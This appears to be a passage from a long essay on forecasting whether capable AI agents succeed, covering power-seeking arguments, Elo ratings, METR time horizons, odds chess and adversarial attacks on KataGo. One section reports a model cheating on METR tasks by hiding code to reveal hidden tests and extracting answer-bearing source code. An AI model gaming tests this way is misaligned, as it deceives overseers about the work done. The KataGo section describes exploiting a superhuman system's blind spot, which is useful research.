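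Whether extra means are worth having depends a lot on what the agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia have desires about her own actions as well as their results, so she might refuse to interrupt her calculation of pi even to get a faster computer. He notes that many earlier mathematical treatments leave such desires out. The friend driving to the airport fits those treatments better, since he wants his passenger to catch the flight and mostly doesn't care which streets he uses. Extra means are more likely to be worth having for an agent like him.

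Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow with a model of this kind. His agent has random preferences over final outcomes, and he measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. If one choice lets the agent do everything a second choice would and more, the agent is more likely to pick the first than the second. If the first choice widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it, and may accept some risk to gain that wider range. With some idealisation, survival counts as power in this sense, and so does free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

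Tarsney agrees that real choices rarely look like this, because most open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied rather than 92%. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance rather than 11%. Nobody can say which option offers more power in general, or which one a typical agent would choose, without knowing something about typical goals.

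He thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No agent in his model would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis predicts much less about an agent living among others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

A predictor who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still forecast that it will stay within physical limits, and that it will probably take an advantage that is useful for almost anything and requires giving up almost nothing. He can be less sure that it will keep its options open when that means giving something up, and he has no general reason to expect it to gather resources or protect itself regardless of what it must give up. Gallow concludes that the three biases he identifies give at best weak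 support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's result may depend on assuming total ignorance of the agent's goals. Predictors are rarely that ignorant. Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. He sets this point aside for the sake of argument, but it matters a great deal for forecasts about real systems.

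Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training shapes goals. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve learned to find one object, and the rest learned one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, in 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

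The agents mostly behaved consistently with unfamiliar pairs. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players, and in about 90% of cases the scores correctly predicted which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent that had learned to find one object and then another kept some of its preference for the first, so its latest target was not its only goal. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's preferences considerably.

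Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, and it did well even on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, with goals the researchers could list in advance. Predicting a large language model's preferences means considering a much longer training history without such a list.

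## Turning ability into a probability of success

A predictor who knows that an agent is trying to win still has to judge how likely it is to succeed. In chess, he can estimate this fairly well from the two players' Elo ratings, without looking at the board. Arpad Elo devised the rating system, which FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970.

Suppose every player has a strength s, and that when A plays B, A can expect to take a share s_A/(s_A + s_B) of the points. A player three times as strong as her opponent would then score three points for every one of his. A rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 log₁₀ s, so ten times the strength is worth 400 points. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s_A gives

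E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's rating minus B's. E is A's *expected score*, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The formula assumes that these ratios multiply. If A outscores B by ten to one and B outscores C by ten to one, A should outscore C by a hundred to one. This lets a predictor forecast a game between A and C even if they have never met, but the assumption could be wrong, for example if C's style is especially effective against A.

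In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg derives the same formula another way. Each player's performance varies from game to game around their rating, and whoever performs better wins. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, with the same spread for every player, the chance that A outperforms B is exactly E. Berg points out that assuming equal spread is restrictive, since strong players may well be more consistent than weak ones. The model also leaves out draws.

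After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for established top players. A champion with an expected score of 0.99 gains 0.1 points for a win and loses 9.9 points for a defeat. These changes cancel out in the long run if 0.99 is right, but if it is too high, her rating falls until the forecasts match her results.

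This calculation doesn't use a model of how anyone plays. RYK, the machine that draws its moves from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov, would soon have a low rating if it entered tournaments. That rating would distinguish it from Kasparov, which Yudkowsky's guesses about moves can't do.

### Expected scores and draws

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a player with an expected score of 0.76 wins less than 76% of the time if some games are drawn. If E is the stronger player's expected score and D is the probability of a draw, that player wins with probability E − D/2 and loses with probability 1 − E − D/2. In Berg's data on chess engines, the strongest evenly matched programs drew up to 84% of their games. At that draw rate, each program has an expected score of 0.5 but wins only about 8% of the time.

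The share of draws also depends on how good the players are. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted separate curves for wins and losses to 7.7 million games. With White 200 points ahead, his formula gives a player rated 1900 a 68% chance of winning, a 20% chance of a draw and a 12% chance of losing. For a player rated 2500, the figures are 60%, 33% and 7%. (Milvang's text gives 69.3%, 17.3% and 13.4% for the second case, but his own formula produces numbers like these only for the weaker pair, so this looks like a slip.)

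The same arithmetic applies to a top engine playing the best human. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and Magnus Carlsen a peak of 2882, the highest any person has reached. The 818-point gap implies an expected score of 0.991 for Stockfish, so Carlsen would score about 0.9 points in a hundred games. The essay suggests that a point for Carlsen would almost certainly come from two draws. In that case he would draw nearly two games in a hundred and never win. If there were no draws, he would win about one game in 111. The formula fits both cases equally well, so the ratings can't show whether Carlsen could ever beat Stockfish.

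### Large gaps

Berg tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. The formula ignores who moves first, so White scored 0.04 points a game more than expected, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. Weaker players also did better against much stronger ones than the formula implies. For a player rated 2400 playing White against Carlsen, then rated 2872, the formula gives an expected score of 0.06. Berg's correction raises it to 0.15. He warns that the correction may be less accurate at this extreme, and the very best players seldom enter tournaments where they would meet such opponents.

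Among players with lower ratings, the error was large enough for FIDE to act. In 2015 Milvang had studied more than 53,000 tournaments and found that the results didn't follow FIDE's tables. In March 2024 FIDE raised all ratings between 1000 and 2000 towards 2000, shrinking the gaps between them by 40%. For example, two players rated 1500 and 1700 were now rated 1700 and 1820, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The players' abilities hadn't changed, and a predictor who had trusted the old ratings would have been too confident in the favourite.

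At enormous gaps the formula gives odds that nobody could check. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates his own rating at about 1100 and calculates that he would beat a version of Stockfish rated 3549 about once in 1.3 million games. He thinks his real chance is roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. If the program crashed and forfeited one game in 10,000, his chance would be 130 times what the formula gives, and making Stockfish any stronger at chess wouldn't reduce it. (He also found that he could usually win if Stockfish started without its queen, a handicap that the ratings don't cover.)

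Engine ratings are also hard to compare with human ratings, because top engines earn theirs mostly by playing one another. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would change every forecast for a game between an engine and a person but none for games between engines. If Stockfish's 3700 were 300 points too high on the human scale, Carlsen's expected score against it would be about 0.05 instead of 0.01.

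A rating point may not mean the same thing for engines as for people. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, Berg found that the weaker side scored less than the formula implies, the opposite of the human pattern. An engine rated 3400 with the white pieces did as well against one rated 3200 as if it had 119 extra points, which raises its expected score from 0.76 to 0.86. These results don't show which pattern a match between Stockfish and Carlsen would follow. Stockfish should win easily under either, but its expected score can't be forecast reliably to two decimal places.

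### Tasks in place of opponents

The same curve works when the agent faces a task instead of an opponent, with the task's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. The hard part is finding a scale for difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the human time for tasks at which the system should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the system can work, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes.

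METR gives a system a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and tries each one several times. It then fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length and h is the system's time horizon. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then equal to (h/t)^β. In Elo's formula the odds are the ratio of two strengths. Here they are the ratio of the horizon to the length of the task, raised to a power β that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

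In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this curve, the model has about an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task. Making a task ten times longer reduces the odds of success as much as raising a chess opponent's rating by about 240 points. Because the probability falls gradually, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model reliably completes shorter tasks.

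The 12-hour estimate is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set contained no task longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do many of the long ones, so the results gave little evidence of the task length at which it would stop succeeding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

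When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about seven hours. The human times are also rough. One person's time on a task is often two or three times METR's estimate of its true length, and for some tasks METR has only a researcher's guess. Correcting for this might lower the estimate by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the correction.

Better results can also shorten the estimated horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, including the ones that failed, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve makes failure at a very easy task almost impossible, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Similarly, METR (2026) noted in a January post on the measure's limitations that doing better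 on very hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. The careless failures resemble the bug in titotal's games, since they have little to do with difficulty and the formula doesn't account for them.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short.

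On 20 November METR released a new set of results that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

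### What counts as a success

A time horizon also depends on what the scorer accepts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

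| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

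The right row depends on the outcome the predictor wants to forecast. A predictor should count cheating as success if he wants to know whether the model will get past an automatic scorer, but as failure if he needs working software. If he wants to know what the model could do when it tries to solve the problem honestly, even the first row may mislead him, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

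Cheating can also go unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Anyone who relied on the automatic scores to make predictions would have been too optimistic about these long tasks, for which they had the least data.

### Forecasting a single task

A 50% chance at a two-hour task could mean that the system always solves half of such tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR found a mix of the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. A predictor who gave each of these tasks a 50% chance would be well calibrated but would have no discrimination,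 like the chess player who gives every legal move the same probability.

To do better he needs to know how hard the particular task is for that kind of agent. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates this from results. A common version gives the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a describes how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of who answered what. A question that only the best candidates get right ends up with a high b, and a candidate who gets such questions right ends up with a high θ. If the "question" is another chess player and a is ln 10/400, this is Elo's formula.

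Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied the theory to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on how long people take but can also vary with the family of similar tasks it belongs to and by chance. They also used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The estimated curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the older ones did.

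A completely new task has no past results to show how difficult it is, so its difficulty has to be estimated another way, such as by how long it would take a human. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed method called ADeLe. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, mostly for how much it demands of some ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. An AI system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so each system gets a profile instead of a single score. A second program is trained on past results to predict from the 18 ratings whether the system will answer a new question correctly.

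ADeLe's forecasts were about 88% accurate for well-known models such as GPT-4o, but always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would already be 80% accurate. Stronger evidence for ADeLe is that it beat predictors that learned directly from the wording of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. The questions came from existing benchmarks and had definite answers, which makes them much easier to rate than a week of software work.

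A single score can be misleading even for comparing two systems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from the research group Epoch AI, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone choosing between them for a programming job by overall score would have picked the one with the lower software score.

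### How well people forecast AI success

Most people use none of these formulas and judge what an AI system can do from a few successes and failures they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 kinds of task, of how seeing an answer to one question changes what people expect on another. It then compared these expectations with how language models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People who had seen a large model answer well were confident that it would also succeed on other questions, sometimes wrongly.

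One reason may be that people assume AI systems find the same things hard as they do. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI Performance*, 2024), people inferred too much from an AI system's failures at tasks that are easy for humans and from its successes at tasks that are hard for them. Human difficulty is a sensible guide when judging a person, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. Nguyen and Fithian find that the time a task takes humans is also a good guide to its difficulty for AI across METR's tasks as a whole, but it is much less reliable for comparing any two particular tasks.

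Experts have trouble too, particularly in forecasting how able future systems will be. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems.

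About one in 43 events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% will happen, so a single such surprise doesn't prove bad calibration. But the tournament also asked about three AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI reached by mid-2025. The specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. These misses aren't independent, because faster progress in AI would cause all of them at once, but they are all in the direction of underestimating progress.

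By late 2026 the olympiad was a modest achievement for AI. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). This settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

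More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range if it is comparable with the older ones.

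A forecast about answering without written reasoning was less accurate. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the researchers report that, using data up to April 2026, they had expected time horizons for such answers to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

Forecasters who respond by expecting success at everything will make the opposite mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest overall scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's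 researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A predictor who has only seen results from such tasks has much less evidence about work that a person has to judge.

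## Where the stronger agent should not be expected to succeed

Chess players earn their ratings in games where both sides start with the same pieces, so ratings are a poor guide to games played at odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a queen.

### Chess without a queen

titotal, the player rated about 1100 who had almost no chance against Stockfish from a level start, played it ten times at queen odds and lost only once, when he blundered his own queen. His method was to avoid gross mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. In the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. He therefore started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops have gone, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps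 with.

When Stockfish played without two bishops, titotal won two of the four games he describes. When it played without a rook, he lost about twenty in a row before he drew one, and he needed about thirty more games to get a win. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, so piece values are a poor predictor of these results. titotal thinks this is because a rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game. Stockfish had won back most of the missing material by the time his extra rook could do anything.

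A handicap matters more to a good player than to a bad one. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess programs, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away anyway. This is why, when titotal was a child, his father could often beat him without a queen.

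Programs built for odds play have since done far better than Stockfish did in these games, so the games don't establish that nobody, however able, can give a careful club player a queen and still win. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes a version of Leela Chess Zero that its developers trained on games at knight odds against a program imitating strong human play. It beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 games and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same handicap.

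Leela can give rook odds to most masters, even in slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with prize money in which people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Against the titled players among them, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% on Stockfish's measure of accuracy, and some people scored over 90% and lost.

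Leela can give larger odds in fast games, known as blitz. At rook odds it won 39 games, lost 9 and drew 11 against grandmasters in the world's top fifty. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights, with a prize for the first titled player to score more than half over thirty consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played over 400 games, with three minutes each and an extra second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. At full queen odds, according to Leela Chess Zero, a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz, which is more than a thousand rating points above titotal's level.

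These programs are not simply better at chess than Stockfish. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that ordinary search can make a program play worse at queen odds. Such search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies the program can find. Against that opponent, a side without its queen loses whatever it does, and searching deeper makes it clearer that the program's traps would fail. Joshi's alternative stops improving the opponent's replies once the program has examined a position a few times. After that, it picks those replies in the same proportions as before, mistakes included, while it keeps improving the program's own plans.

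| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

A predictor who knew only that the program had gone from 800 positions to 20,000 would have expected it to do better against the same opponent, and with ordinary search that prediction would have been wrong. The odds an agent can overcome therefore depend on what its makers optimised it for. Stockfish's developers optimised it to beat strong programs from level positions, so titotal's wins were evidence about Stockfish rather than about the limits of chess.

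Leela's results depend a good deal on how much time the players have. In a blitz match at knight odds, it beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, by 14 to 2. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost at rook odds by 9½ to 4½, having expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. But in a slow match at knight odds, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two games and lost one, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength as well. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual.

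Skill still can't make up for every handicap, since no player can give checkmate with only a king. In a comment on that post, someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in their life describes beating Leela, after several failures, when it lacked both bishops and both knights.

### A champion that loses to a bad player

A predictor who expects the stronger agent to win can also be wrong when the game has no handicap. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost nearly every game to a program that amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained this second program, the *adversary*, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's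 own.

Go players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
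|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still won most of the games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

No set of ratings can fit these results. Call the adversary's rating A, KataGo's K and an amateur's H. The adversary usually beats KataGo, so A − K should be positive. KataGo beats the amateur, so K − H should be positive, and the amateur beats the adversary, so H − A should be positive too. But

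(A − K) + (K − H) + (H − A) = 0

whatever the three numbers are, so they can't all be positive. If someone worked out the adversary's rating only from its 97.3% score against KataGo, they would put it about 620 points above KataGo and expect it to crush any human. A single number works as long as future opponents resemble the ones who produced it. It doesn't measure how an agent will do against somebody who has gone looking for its weaknesses.

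A person can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to copy its method without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* cites a Financial Times report that he won 14 games out of 15. Pelrine won without being better at Go than KataGo, because he knew about a weakness that its ordinary opponents didn't.

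KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks, which searched only 32 positions a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions a move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and found that it still failed. One new adversary won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, the adversary won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work. After KataGo's developer added the new attacks to the training, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network,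 even at 65,536 positions.

Researchers also spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo could defeat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still beat it 42% of the time at 65,536 positions. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defence, won 81% of games at 512 positions. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence helped somewhat. People find the variations on the ring attack subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have to learn each one separately.

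Tseng and colleagues thought the type of neural network might explain the weakness to ring attacks, so they built a Go program around a different type. *Vision transformer* reports that this program is just short of superhuman strength and that ring attacks beat it too. The researchers now suspect the training method, because a program that learns by playing copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistaken idea of when a ring is safe.

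Chess programs have blind spots too, but these rarely cause them to lose a game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a *fortress*, a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that Black will draw just by moving his king back and forth. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In the essay's example, Leela did no better.

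A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of games between versions of the program. Fortresses are so rare in these games that recognising them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that recognises them. A person who knows about fortresses can correct Stockfish's evaluation of certain positions, but will still lose to it unless they can steer the game into a fortress. Pelrine, by contrast, could steer KataGo into building a ring nearly every time.

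### Chaos and luck

Sometimes an agent fails because nobody could have known enough to succeed. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits what any mind can predict, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. Co-author Jeffrey Heninger worked out what this means for a pinball bouncing between round bumpers.

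Suppose the ball is heading for the middle of a bumper but is off to one side by a small distance δ. It meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and it leaves in a direction that is wrong by about 2δ/R, where R is the bumper's radius plus the ball's. By the time it has travelled a distance L to the next bumper, it is off by about

δ(1 + 2L/R).

If L is twice R, each bounce multiplies the error by five, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, has then grown to 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

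Measuring a pinball's position more precisely does little to help predict its path. Someone who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces, and an instrument a million times more precise would let them follow it for fewer than nine more. Once an agent can do the calculations, greater intelligence doesn't help either, because the agent still doesn't know the ball's exact position. A weak predictor can therefore be confident that no agent that can only launch the ball will be able to choose which bumper it hits twentieth.

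An agent can control some things it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast because it checks the temperature every hour and responds. A pinball player who could nudge the ball could do the same. If she can place it to within a millimetre before each bounce, it will be about five millimetres off at the next bumper, where she can correct it again, so the errors don't build up. Because the error grows fivefold at every bounce, she needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information each time to correct it. Control theorists call the general version of this the data-rate theorem.

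Chaos can even help her, because the table magnifies her nudges as well as her errors. A tiny push will send the ball somewhere quite different, and she can use this as long as she can calculate the next few bounces. She might also put up a rail that leads the ball straight to its target.

To predict whether an agent will succeed, a predictor has to know how fast errors grow compared with how often the agent can observe and act. Weather forecasts for a particular day are of little use more than about two weeks ahead, so an agent that can only give the atmosphere one small push today can't arrange a dry afternoon for a wedding next summer. If the agent can still act next summer, it can keep the guests dry by hiring a tent.

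Luck similarly limits how confidently we can predict that the stronger agent will succeed, but repetition often removes this limit. Suppose the better player of a dice game has a 55% chance of winning each game. She has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Repetition doesn't help in a fair lottery, because nothing she knows is connected to the winning number.

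### When knowing more makes an agent worse off

A predictor might at least expect that, other things being equal, an agent that knows more will do no worse. For an agent acting alone, this is a theorem. Suppose the agent chooses an action a, the world is in some unknown state s, and u(a, s) is how much the agent likes the result. Before choosing, it can observe a signal x for free. Then

E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

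The left side is what the agent expects to get if it looks at the signal and then chooses the best action. The right side is what it expects to get if it chooses without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still do what it would have done without looking. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a proof of this in 1967.

The theorem assumes that the agent interprets the signal correctly. Leela plays worse with deeper search at queen odds, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search relied on a false assumption about the opponent. The theorem also assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has seen the signal.

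In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the result holds even if the opponent does respond. The most that a player can guarantee herself is

max_σ min_τ U(σ, τ),

where σ is her strategy, τ is her opponent's and U is her average payoff. Information gives her more strategies to choose from, and the best item on a longer list can't be worse than the best on a shorter one. The minimum already allows for an opponent who knows what she can see and makes the most of it. Chess is zero-sum, which is one reason it is such a favourable example for anyone who expects ability to win.

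Other games are different. Suppose Ann and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive on. The table lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can foresee the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time and gets 2 on average. Now suppose Ann can foresee what Ben will do, and Ben knows it. He drives on because he knows she will foresee this and swerve. She does, so she gets 1 and he gets 4.

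Her foresight would have been useful if Ben hadn't known about it. He would have kept swerving half the time, and she would have averaged 2.5 by driving on whenever he swerved and swerving whenever he didn't. She loses because Ben can rely on her to respond sensibly to what she foresees. She would also be safe if he believed she would drive on regardless, but he has no reason to believe it, because when the moment comes she would rather swerve and get 1 than drive on and get 0.

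### Agent simulates predictor

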